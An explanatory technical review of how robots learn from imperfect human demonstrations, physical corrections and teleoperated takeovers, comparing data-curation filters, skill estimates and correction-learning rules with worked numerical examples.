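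Voting can correct brief errors but not a lasting change in the signal, because the same wrong gesture could then win every vote. The researchers retrained the system a median of twice a day, most often because a sleeve had shifted or the contact between skin and electrodes had changed.

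## What happens when robots are trained on clumsy demonstrations?

Behavioural cloning copies a person's slips along with everything else. The harm a slip does depends largely on whether the same error recurs in the same situation.

### Which errors average out?

Training usually adjusts the policy to make the squared difference between its actions and the recorded ones as small as possible. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, split this loss into two parts. In any one situation:

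average loss = (policy's action − average recorded action)² + variance of recorded actions

Training can reduce only the first part. The second part, which they call the noise floor, is the same for every policy.

Suppose a person steering towards the cup always means to move at 5 centimetres per second at a certain point. In four recordings, they actually move at 3, 4, 6 and 7, which average 5. A policy that moves at 5 has a squared-error loss of 2.5, equal to the variance of the recorded speeds, and one that moves at 6 has a loss of 3.5. Training therefore favours 5, the intended speed, even though the person never moved at that speed in the recordings.

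If a worn joystick adds 2 to every command, the recorded speeds become 5, 6, 8 and 9. The policy learns to move at 7, and its loss is still 2.5, so the bias can't be detected from the loss. More data from the same joystick would not remove it.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the noise floor limits how small the robot's error can become at each step. In the example, it limits only the loss, since the policy that moves at 5 is exactly right. Noise does harm mainly by increasing the number of recordings the robot needs to find the right average.

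Averaging can also create errors that nobody made. If the arm passes to the left of a glass in half the recordings and to the right in the other half, the average path hits the glass. Some newer policies, such as diffusion policies, learn a range of likely actions instead of one average, so they can keep both routes. But a policy that reproduces this range accurately will also reproduce a slip about as often as people made it.

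Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared scattered and consistent errors in a simulated task where an arm carries an object to a goal. Bedi damaged 40 per cent of the demonstrations, using shaky movement, tremor, detours and recordings cut short in one version, and a gripper that opened too early and dropped the object in the other. Each policy learned from 150 demonstrations.

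| Training data | Success with slight disturbances | Success with early release |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged demonstrations only | 72% | 63% |
| Damaged set, unfiltered | 55% | 36% |
| Damaged set, best automatic filter | 71% | 48% |
| Damaged set, smoothness filter | 70% | 27% |

Bedi explains that shaking averages out, whereas an early release teaches the robot a specific wrong action at a specific point. The smoothness filter made results worse for early releases because it tended to rate those demonstrations as smoother. The only filter that clearly helped with early releases compared the arm's path in each recording with the paths in that recording's nearest neighbours.

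The success rates are rough. The two figures for undamaged data differ by nearly ten points on the same task, and some results varied by 20 points between training runs. The first version also includes detours and shortened recordings, whose errors don't average to zero, so it doesn't test random error alone.

### How do small errors grow?

A policy's error at one step changes the situation it faces at the next. If the arm drifts to a place that no demonstration visited, the policy has no example to follow there, and its next action may be worse. A standard result limits the damage:

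extra cost ≤ H² × ε

H is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the average error at each step, measured in the situations the demonstrator visited. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and never recovers. In a 10-step task, it has ten chances to go wrong and can lose at most ten steps each time, so its expected loss is at most 10 × 0.01 × 10, or one step. Doubling the task to 20 steps quadruples this limit to four steps.

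This is a worst case, and a robot that can get back on course loses much less. A demonstrator who never strays gives it no examples of recovering, which is one reason to keep some clumsy recordings.

### Are weaker operators' recordings worth keeping?

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) made this question easier to study. It compared six learning algorithms on eight tasks and released the data, now known as robomimic. Some of the datasets contain 300 successful demonstrations from six people, who are grouped as "better", "okay" and "worse" operators.

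In the Square task, a robot arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. The figures below are for a form of behavioural cloning with a memory of recent steps. They come from a comparison in the robomimic study, reprinted in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022).

| Operators in the training data | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
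| Worse | 100 | 39% |
| Better | 100 | 66% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 73% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 74% |
| All | 300 | 78% |

The better operators' recordings were much more useful per demonstration, but adding the worse operators' recordings to them still helped. A filter therefore has to remove enough error to make up for the data it discards. All of these demonstrations succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show whether keeping failures would help.

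### Does smooth mean skilled?

Kulkarni and colleagues' method, RINSE, ranks demonstrations by smoothness and trains only on the top of the list. They justify this with minimum-jerk theory and signal-dependent noise, and argue that smoothness is part of what skill is. RINSE offers two scores:

- Spectral arc length (SAL) breaks the gripper's speed over time into slow and fast oscillations. A few deliberate strokes give a good score, and many small adjustments give a poor one.
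- Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) cuts the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and measures how far the real path strays from it. The cuts are meant to avoid penalising the abrupt changes of motion that come with grasping and releasing.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | SAL | TED | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 55% | 46% | 39% |
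| Transport, better operators | 25 of 50 | 54% | 36% | 42% |
| Tool Hang, proficient operators | 100 of 200 | 71% | 58% | 63% |
| Square, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| Push Block, real robot | 100 of 200 | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Pick and Place, real robot | 40 of 80 | 68% | 76% | 76% |

The best result in simulation is a gain of 16 percentage points on Transport, a two-arm task, with one-sixth of the data. On the real robot, TED gained 20 points on Push Block with half the data, succeeding in 22 of 25 attempts, compared with 17 of 25 for the policy trained on all the data. Policies trained on random halves of the same data succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average, which is good evidence that the choice of demonstrations mattered as well as their number.

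In several rows, though, filtering by one of the scores did worse than no filtering, and it wasn't always the same score. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest SAL for long movements through free space and TED for precise work in contact with objects. But SAL worked better on Tool Hang, and TED worked better on Push Block and on Pick and Place.

*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested what the two scores measure. On robomimic's Can task, in which an arm moves a can, SAL ranked a better operator's recording above a worse operator's 95 per cent of the time. Ranking the recordings by length alone did so 96 per cent of the time. The worse operators took about twice as long, and SAL adds up more terms for longer recordings. Among recordings of nearly equal length, SAL was right only 63 per cent of the time, while average jerk, the cruder measure that SAL and TED were meant to replace,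 was right 90 per cent of the time. The same reversal appeared on the Square task.

Smoothness therefore indicates skill to some extent, although the evidence from recordings of equal length is limited. The Can comparison included only seven recordings from worse operators. The published comparisons for Transport don't include a policy trained on the 50 shortest demonstrations, which might have done as well as the policy trained on the demonstrations SAL chose.

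Smoothness was a poorer guide to success. Bassi used 3,900 equal-length attempts by a computer program, 18 per cent of which succeeded. SAL did no better than guessing, and TED tended to rank failures above successes. Policies trained on the half that TED ranked higher succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those trained on a random half and 89 per cent for those trained only on successful attempts.

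In the recordings Bassi inspected, successful attempts needed a large, decisive movement down to the can, which a smooth curve could not follow closely. In failed attempts, the robot hovered while opening and closing its gripper, and its movement stayed close to the curve.

RINSE is designed for data from which failures have already been removed, so this doesn't test it as intended. Bassi also had to rebuild TED from the published description, and people may fail in different ways from a program. Choosing demonstrations by jerk made no detectable difference with the first kind of policy. But when Bassi trained diffusion policies, the half of the demonstrations with the least jerk gave 21 per cent success, compared with 12 per cent for a random half. A filter that helps one learning method may therefore not help another.

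Hesitation in a demonstration can harm the learned policy even when the motion is smooth. Suppose a person pauses above a cup for two seconds while the robot records 20 commands a second, then moves down at 5 centimetres per second. If the policy's only input is the arm's position, its training data for that position contains 40 commands to stay still and one to move. These average about 0.1 centimetres per second, so the robot nearly stops there. The person may have paused to check the grip, but the robot copies the pause without the reason for it.

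### Learning from people in a retirement home

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposes another score for rough movement. The score adds up the power of the gripper's motion at every frequency, and a lower total is supposed to mean a smoother demonstration. The paper compares it with two established methods. DemInf estimates how much knowing the situation helps predict the demonstrator's action, so it favours consistent demonstrations. CUPID runs a trained policy and estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered its success.

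The table gives success rates after each method removed half of a dataset from 15 non-expert users. For "Human labels", the researchers removed the demonstrations that people had rated lowest in quality.

| Task and input | All data | Human labels | DemInf | CUPID | Spectral power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, positions | 31% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 86% |
| Square, positions | 44% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 79% |
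| Can, camera images | 5% | 27% | 21% | 19% | 21% |
| Square, camera images | 21% | 29% | 28% | 8% | 34% |

The new score took 10 seconds to rank a dataset, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID.

As printed, however, the formula doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the sum of the squared positions and the number of samples. Shuffling the positions would make the motion jerky but leave the score unchanged. The same movement at half speed would score two to four times as high, depending on how the power is scaled. The score probably works because people who struggle take longer, just as SAL's success on the Can task came largely from length, so it would also penalise a slow, careful demonstrator.

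Sojib, Arthanat and Begum also asked five older adults to teach a robot to open a microwave. The four who gave their ages were between 79 and 86. Each steered the arm with a 3D mouse and a virtual-reality headset and recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations. The researchers used these to fine-tune a separate copy of π0.5, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The average success rate was 15 per cent with all the demonstrations, 27 per cent with the 60 per cent ranked highest by DemInf, and 38 per cent with those selected using the new score.

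The fifth participant's robot did better with DemInf, at 35 per cent compared with 15, a gap of four attempts out of 20. The experiment did not include a random selection of the same size for comparison. Its practice of ranking each person's recordings only against their own is worth copying, because it prevented a consistently slow person's recordings from all being discarded in favour of faster ones.

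### Keeping the good parts of a bad demonstration

A person who fumbles the coffee pod may still close the machine's lid perfectly. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, designed a method that keeps the second part and drops the first:

1. A neural network learns to imitate the demonstrations and gives each a weight. The weight falls if the person's actions, route or final position differ from what most people did.
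2. A script cuts each demonstration into subtasks, for example when the gripper opens.
3. For each subtask, the method describes the typical range of situations in the good demonstrations and measures how far every recording departs from it. The measure, called Mahalanobis distance, counts a departure as larger in directions where good demonstrations vary little.
4. The method discards a set number of the most unusual subtasks.

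In simulation, five people with no technical background supplied the flawed demonstrations, and an expert supplied the rest. The average success rate across four tasks was 65 per cent with all the data, 71 per cent when the researchers removed the known flawed demonstrations entirely, and 73 per cent with Good-in-Bad. The difference between the last two is too small to show which works better.

The real-robot results look much stronger. A robot had to pick up a toy broccoli, put it in a drawer and close the drawer.

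| Training data | Whole task completed |
|---|---|
| All 60 demonstrations | 15% |
| The 40 good demonstrations | 15% |
| DemInf's selection | 40% |
| Selection of whole demonstrations by consistency | 45% |
| Good-in-Bad's selection | 70% |

Another automatic method, S2I, never succeeded, and the researchers suspect imprecise camera calibration. Oddly, the 40 demonstrations recorded as good did much worse than the automatic selections in the table. The flawed demonstrations may have contained useful segments, as the researchers believe, but results may also vary a lot between training runs. Two of the researchers made the flawed recordings themselves by imitating common mistakes, because they considered it unsafe to let novices make real ones.

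The method assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, but it can tolerate more than one good way of doing a task. In a test with 20 demonstrations that lifted a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right and 20 with errors, its first stage picked out exactly the 20 with errors. But each handle was used as often as errors occurred. If only two demonstrations had used the left handle, the method might have treated them as mistakes.

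### Judging demonstrations by their effect

A filter that is better at finding bad demonstrations does not necessarily produce a better robot. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) recorded 80 demonstrations of a simulated arm carrying a bowl, and in 64 of them the arm dropped it. Bedi then used several filters to select 60 demonstrations each. A score based on when the gripper opened was the best at telling good demonstrations from bad, but the policy trained on its selection succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. The policy trained using a score that was worse at telling them apart succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

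The 90 per cent success rate needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were good, so any set of 60 includes at least 44 in which the bowl was dropped, and training on all 80 gave 3 per cent success. The score used to get the 90 per cent also compared each recording with a separate set of clean demonstrations, which someone cleaning real data may not have.

CUPID directly measures how demonstrations affect the policy, but the robot has to run a policy trained partly on bad data, which can be risky around people. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) describes a faster method that runs the candidate demonstrations through a policy without training on them. On one group of benchmarks, it took about two minutes per task, compared with 13 minutes to more than eight hours for methods that estimate the effect on performance, and achieved success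 rates at least as high.

Another approach is to ask where an error would matter. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, train a second program to add small disturbances to a robot's actions and make it fail. They use what the program learns to score each moment of a demonstration:

criticality = max over δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a)

Here, s is the situation, a is the demonstrated action, and δ is a small disturbance. Q is higher when failure is more likely. If no small disturbance makes failure more likely, the criticality is zero.

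In a hammering task, criticality was highest just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. A small error there could make the hammer fall later. Ciftci and colleagues trained new policies that gave critical moments more weight. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5 to 61.5 per cent. Training on only a quarter of the data, chosen by criticality, resulted in 54 per cent success. With π0.5 on a real arm, success rose from 56 to 76 per cent at stacking cubes and from 56 to 88 per cent at hanging a roll of tape on a hook, over 25 attempts each.

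The weighting made no difference when inserting a peg, where the original policy was already fairly accurate at the critical moments. The method also requires making the robot fail on purpose, with 50 attempts for the cubes and 150 for the tape.

A criticality score doesn't show whether the person made an error. If a demonstrator's hand shakes as the gripper closes on a cup, giving that moment extra weight in training teaches the robot the shake more thoroughly. The score would be more useful alongside an estimate of error, because a deviation that can't affect the outcome may be safe to leave in the data whatever caused it.

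### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the dataset records who made each demonstration, a robot can learn whom to trust. Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED, learns a policy and each person's skill together. For a choice between separate actions, it assumes:

P(action) = ρ × P(action under the good policy) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

The skill ρ runs from 0 (random) to 1 (as good as the policy). With four possible actions and a ρ of 0.6, a person takes the right action 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. For continuous movements, lower skill means a wider spread around the good action. The method can also let skill depend on the situation, so that it learns grasping from one person and pouring from another.

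In a simulated test of that idea, three demonstrators each mastered one of three rooms in a simple game and acted almost at random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

The gains on human data were smaller. On robomimic's Square task, ILEED raised the success rate from 66 to 73 per cent with the better operators' data and from 39 to 47 per cent with the worse operators' data. With data from all six people, which had the widest range of skill, ILEED and the method that ignored skill both scored 78 per cent.

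ILEED's ρ has the same weakness as the rationality coefficient β, because it represents every departure from the good policy as random. If one person always releases the cup too early, ILEED can only model that person as erratic. If most people release it too early, ILEED learns early release as part of the good policy.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for errors that follow a pattern. They assume that each demonstrator mixes good and bad behaviour in a different proportion. Their program learns to predict who produced each action, and uses the differences between people to sort the actions into two groups. The recordings don't show which group is the good one, so the program sometimes reverses them and rates the worst demonstrator as the best. An expert therefore checks five actions, though checking only one worked about as well.

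This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors, and here a very small amount of outside information was enough to separate them. But the test was unusually easy because all six demonstrators were simulated and their bad actions came from the same half-trained policy, whereas six people would each be clumsy in a different way.

### Slip, mistake or a different goal?

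These methods all look for recordings that would make a robot worse at a given task. The table shows how each would treat the three possible explanations for an odd command.

| Method | The hand slipped | The person chose wrongly | The person wanted something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness (RINSE, jerk) | Finds shaky slips | Misses a smooth mistake | Misses it |
| Agreement with others (Good-in-Bad) | Finds slips that take the arm somewhere unusual | Finds it if most people chose better | Rejects it if it is rare |
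| Effect on success (CUPID) | Finds it if it lowers success | Finds it if it lowers success | Rejects it if it doesn't count as success |
| Criticality | Shows only where a slip would matter | May flag a success that nearly failed | Misses it |
| Skill estimates (ILEED) | Counts it as low skill | Counts it as low skill, unless most people share it | Counts it as low skill |

None of these methods can distinguish a different goal from an error. This rarely matters in a laboratory, where the researcher has told everyone to fetch the cup. In a home, an unusual recording may be the one the user cares about most. Someone who can reach only the left edge of the table might always have the robot set the cup down there. A filter based on what other people do would discard those recordings and teach the robot to put the cup out of that person's reach.

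The same problem affects people whose movements are rough because of a disability. Suppose six demonstrators, one of whom has a tremor, make 300 recordings in total, and a filter keeps the 50 smoothest. It will probably discard everything the person with the tremor recorded. Yet much of a tremor averages out over many recordings, and a low-pass filter can remove most of the rest, so the discarded data may have shown clearly where that person wanted the cup.

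Even the choice of interface can lower a smoothness score. Kulkarni and colleagues found that people produced the smoothest recordings when they guided the arm by hand, rougher ones with a virtual-reality controller and the roughest with a 3D mouse. The success rates of policies trained on the data followed the same order, so the scores are informative. But someone who can't guide the arm by hand would score badly however skilled they were. Ranking each recording only against others made by the same person with the same interface would avoid most of this unfairness.

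### Errors that teach the robot to recover

Suppose a person's hand jerks left on the way to a cup, and they steer back to the right. The recording contains a few wrong commands given in front of the cup, followed by several correct ones given from beside it. The wrong commands teach the robot to stray, but the corrections teach it how to return if it does, which limits compounding error. An ideal filter would delete the wrong commands and keep the corrections.

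A filter that judges whole demonstrations can't separate a slip from the recovery that follows, and one based on smoothness will tend to reject a recording because it contains a correction. Cutting by subtask helps only if the slip and the recovery fall into different subtasks. In one of Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues' coffee recordings, the robot nudged a pod upright after a poor first attempt. The nudge was correct, but the measured deviation peaked there because few recordings contained anything similar. The deviation then fell over the next 200 time steps as the task returned to normal. The researchers propose using such a fall to recognise recoveries, but their current method doesn't do so, and its script can cut a recording in the wrong places when someone repeats a failed step.

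Ciftci and colleagues' weighting could help a robot learn more from a recovery at a critical moment, but only if someone has demonstrated one. They note that collecting such examples usually requires experts to anticipate what might go wrong and show how to correct it. Clumsy operators provide these examples without being asked, which may partly explain why the worse operators' recordings improved the results on the Square task, although the extra data alone could also explain the improvement.

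## What does a robot learn from an imprecise correction?

People who recover from a slip while demonstrating a task are correcting their own movement. People can also correct the robot's movement by pushing its arm while it works or by taking over the controls. The robot can then compare what it was about to do with what the person did instead.

Most robot arms don't use this comparison. They yield to a push like a spring and return to their original path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push is information about how the robot should do its task.

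### From a push to a preference

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a robot that scores each path by its features, such as how close a cup stays to the table. Each feature has a weight, which represents how much the person cares about it. When someone pushes the arm, the robot does the following:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end fixed. The bent path is its guess at what the person wanted.
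2. It adds up each feature along both paths.
3. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The update rule for each feature is:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

The learning rate α sets how much the robot learns from one push.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup too high, and a person pushes its arm down. People tend to pull as they push, so the arm also moves sideways, towards the person's body. The push raises "closeness to the table" by 0.4 and "closeness to the person" by 0.2. If α is 0.5 and both weights start at zero, the weights become 0.2 and 0.1. The robot now carries the cup lower, as the person wanted, but also closer to them, so they then have to push it away.

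Ten people compared the learning robot with an arm that yielded when pushed and then returned to its path. They used less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot, though they didn't find it more predictable. But each task involved only one feature besides path length, so an imprecise correction could not teach the robot an unintended preference about some other feature.

### One feature at a time

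In 2018 the same four researchers proposed that the robot assume each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot scales the features so that their changes are comparable, then updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the table weight still rises to 0.2, and the other weight stays at zero.

A simulated user who tended to pull the cup towards their body had to correct the original robot during 5.24 time steps on average, and the one-feature robot during 3.56. When the simulated corrections were perfect, the two robots behaved identically.

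Twelve people then compared the rules on a real arm that carried a cup to a table. In one task, the arm's only error was carrying the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the wrong path and the desired one before they started.

| What the robot learned | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better |
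| Angle of the cup | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Height of the cup | One-feature rule worse | One-feature rule better |

The one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they didn't use significantly less force or time.

Losey and colleagues do not explain why the one-feature rule learned the height less well when only the height was wrong. One possibility is that some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. If a push changes the height by 0.2 and the angle by 0.3, the one-feature rule treats it as a correction of the angle and discards the change in height, which the person intended. The original rule would learn something false about the angle, but it would also learn about the height.

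The rule also discards part of a push when the person means to change two things at once, such as lowering the cup and straightening it in one sweep. Because the robot chooses a feature again at every time step, it can learn both if the person mostly lowers the cup first and mostly straightens it afterwards. If the change in height is larger throughout, the robot learns nothing about the angle.

The better results when both features were wrong suggest that this is not a common problem. But the researchers told participants which rule the robot was using, so some may have adapted by correcting one thing at a time. Users at home might not know to do this.

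Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. But sometimes one correction makes sense only in light of another, as when someone lowers the arm and then fixes the tilt this caused. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method for interpreting such corrections together.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Instead of deciding which part of a push to ignore, the robot can learn from all of it but trust some parts less. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. It replaces the fixed learning rate α with a gain K. In the simplest case, where changing a weight by one changes its feature by one, the gain is:

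K = P / (P + N)

P is the variance of the robot's current estimate of the weight, and N is the variance of the person's errors in correcting that feature. After each correction, P shrinks to (1 − K) × P.

In the earlier example, let P start at 1 for both weights. The person controls height fairly well (N = 1) but sideways movement poorly (N = 4), so the gain is 0.5 for the table weight and 0.2 for the weight for closeness to the person. The table weight rises to 0.2 as before, but the closeness weight rises only to 0.04. Their variances fall to 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, so the robot also has a record of which preference it is less certain about.

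Losey and O'Malley suggest two uses for this record. In their example, a person pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table, and the robot learns to avoid both. A robot that tracks its uncertainty can start its next movement near the table, where it would learn the most from a correction. If nobody is there to correct it, it can plan for the worst of several plausible preferences and stay away from the table.

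In simulations, robots that tracked uncertainty learned faster than one that used the standard rule. The user was also simulated, but its corrections departed from the method's assumptions because it moved only the worst point on the path each time.

The method assumes that errors average out to zero. A consistent error, such as always pulling the arm towards the body, will gradually make the robot confident that the person likes the cup there. The robot's uncertainty falls by an amount it can calculate before seeing the correction, so two pushes in opposite directions reduce it about as much as two that agree.

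### When the robot lacks the right feature

Even a well-aimed push can teach a false preference if the person is correcting something the robot has no feature for. For example, someone who turns a cup upright will probably also raise or lower it a little. If the robot has a feature for the cup's height but none for its angle, it will learn a preference about height.

Bobu and colleagues, who treat a low rationality coefficient β as a sign of such a gap, calculate it for physical corrections by asking whether an easier push would have changed the robot's features in the same way:

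β = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − least effort for the same change))

Effort is the square of the force, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person dislikes effort.

For example, let k be 3 and λ be 1, with height as the only feature. One person pushes down with a force of 4 and sideways with a force of 1. The effort is 16 + 1 = 17, and pushing straight down would have taken 16, so β is 1.5. Another person pushes sideways with a force of 4 to straighten the cup, and down with a force of 1. The effort is again 17, but a downward push with an effort of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much, so β is only 0.09. The low β suggests that this person probably wanted something other than a lower cup.

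The less likely the robot's features are to explain the push, the more the robot then shrinks its usual update. To calibrate this likelihood estimate, the researchers recorded corrections from 12 people whose aims they knew. They then tested the method with another 12 people. When these people corrected something the robot had no feature for, its learned behaviour was significantly closer to the desired behaviour than with a fixed β. When the robot did have the feature, there was no significant difference.

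With this method, the robot ignores most of the push, so it avoids learning a false lesson but still does not learn what the person intended. It may also ignore someone with weak control of their arm who wants the cup lower but pushes mostly sideways.

A robot can also mistake a feature it lacks for one it has. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate a path that kept the cup away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the people who demonstrated them cared about the laptop.

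In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey avoid the problem by learning a reward without a list of features. But the one-feature rule needs that list, so the robot can't use the rule to separate the parts of a push.

### When the person could not do better

Some people know what they want a robot to do but can't demonstrate it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of an inexperienced user who steers a robot arm carrying coffee and can't avoid spilling at least 75 per cent of it. A robot that assumes the user could have kept the cup upright will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

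The mistake comes from the alternatives the robot considers. The noisily rational model compares a demonstration with all the others the person could have given, which Jonnavittula and Losey call the choice set. Robots usually assume that this set includes every movement the arm can make. The table shows the result for a version of the coffee example with β at 5. The robot considers two equally likely goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling it. It scores each demonstration by the share of the coffee kept under the first goal and the share spilled under the second. The user spills 75 per cent.

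| What the robot thinks the user could have spilled | Probability that they wanted to keep the coffee |
|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 8% |
| 75 or 100% | 78% |
| Only 75% | 50% |

In the last row, the robot learns nothing, because a person with no alternatives would give the same demonstration whatever they wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that learning nothing is the worst that can happen if the robot underestimates a perfectly rational person's abilities. If it overestimates those abilities, it can become certain of the wrong goal. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore recommend erring on the side of a choice set that is too small.

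Waiting for the user to reveal their choice set takes too long, because people trying to teach avoid their worst options. With β at 5 and two possible demonstrations, one tilting the cup and one turning it over, the robot has at most a 29 per cent chance of seeing the worse one in 50 attempts. The robot instead generates alternatives that the user could probably have managed: the same movement with more noise, with fewer commands, or with commands that change less often.

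Ten students tested the method with a two-axis joystick and a seven-jointed arm. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate well. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method inferred the intended goals more accurately than either a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that considered only noisier alternatives. However, a joystick's artificial limits may differ from those caused by spasticity or weakness, and the alternatives the method invents might not match the movements that people with these conditions find easy or hard.

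A robot that allows for a person's limits can also mistake a deliberate choice for an error. A person who could have kept all the coffee in the cup, but meant to pour out exactly three-quarters of it, would produce the same demonstration. With the choice set in the second row, the robot would still assign a 78 per cent probability to the person wanting to keep the coffee.

### Taking over from a learned policy

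The newest robots often have no list of features or goals. They run general-purpose vision-language-action models such as π0.5. A person watches the robot work and takes over by teleoperation when it gets into trouble, which produces new training data.

Companies now use takeovers to help improve these models. In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a generalist model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' interventions. On some of the hardest tasks, its method, RECAP, more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate.

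Several systems store the actions recorded during a takeover as correct. The system in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) saves the person's actions and uses a fixed rule to turn the total movement over several time steps into a verbal instruction. A brief jerk will largely cancel out in the total, but a steady sideways pull could end up in the instruction. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), the person can take over fully or make small adjustments while the policy keeps most of the control. The training label is the command that the robot executed, so the label for a small adjustment combines the person's input with the policy's, and may match neither what the person intended nor the policy's own output.

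*ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, criticises this trust in human actions. It lists RECAP and HG-DAgger among the methods that typically assume interventions are optimal. HG-DAgger imitates them directly. The researchers used a humanoid robot that an operator controls through whole-body motion capture. After taking over, even skilled operators hesitated or pulled their hands back while they adapted to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger on such data often hesitated too, and it did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

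ROVE divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It subtracts one point for most steps and 500 points at the end of the adaptation. If the operator needs 50 steps to adapt and 200 to finish, the total is about −750 from the moment of takeover, but only about −200 from the start of the recovery. The operator's first movements therefore count as part of the failure.

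The recovery may also contain errors, so ROVE estimates how well things could go from each situation and favours actions that improve on this estimate. The estimate leans towards the better outcomes in the data. For example, if half of the recoveries from some position score −200 and half score −400, the average is −300. If ROVE penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, its estimate is −220, and the slower recoveries look poor by comparison. However, a lucky recovery can also raise the estimate.

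Over three rounds of attempts and interventions, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for putting bread into a toaster.

### What the moments before a takeover mean

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a takeover is a sign that the robot's last action was wrong. Eight people supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress, or had begun to lose ground, over the preceding steps. People seem to wait until they are convinced that the robot is stuck, so the error that matters may come well before the takeover.

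The corrections were also worse than demonstrations from the same kind of people, and often differed from what the robot finally learned to do. The robot's final policy and the human corrections both led to success about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so the researchers think many of these differences reflect different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A robot that copied every correction could learn conflicting actions.

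Q-OIL instead gives the robot a bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to try them. A simple bonus would also teach the robot to get stuck so that someone would help, because reinforcement learning passes credit back to earlier actions. With a bonus of one point and a discount factor of 0.99, an action ten steps before the takeover would earn about 0.9 points.

To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of value:

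task value = task reward + γ × next task value

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × next task value

The robot chooses actions using the optimistic value, but both estimates use only the task value to account for future steps. The bonus is therefore never carried back to the moments before the takeover. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence, and what the robot keeps depends on success at the task. Success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

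### Which part of a takeover should the robot trust?

*BEE* (2026) addresses the downward push that also moves sideways. Its model predicts how a person would correct a proposed action and how consistent the correction would be in each dimension. The policy must stay close to the person's corrections except in dimensions where they vary.

The weight for each dimension is one divided by the variance of the corrections. If people's corrections vary by 0.2 centimetres in height and by 2 centimetres sideways, height gets 100 times the weight. This weighting fits Todorov and Jordan's theory that people control what matters for the task and let the rest vary. The robot doesn't have to choose a single feature, so it can keep two intended changes from the same correction. But if a worn joystick always pulls to the left, the operator's corrections will look very consistent, and the policy will stay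 close to them, including the error.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a method that tries to infer why a person took over from the robot. A vision-language model receives the scene, the robot's movement before the takeover, the person's movement afterwards and a verbal comment. It proposes simple explanations, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop". The system turns these into cost functions, checks them and uses them to steer the robot without retraining it. Combining several interventions can rule out explanations that fit only one of them.

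An explanation, right or wrong, can carry over to scenes where nobody has intervened, which a stored action can't easily do. If an operator's hand accidentally drifts away from a glass, a robot that copies the action may repeat the detour only in similar positions, while one that infers a wish to avoid glasses may stay away from every glass. The verbal comment is a useful safeguard because an operator whose hand slips is unlikely to make a matching mistake in speech.

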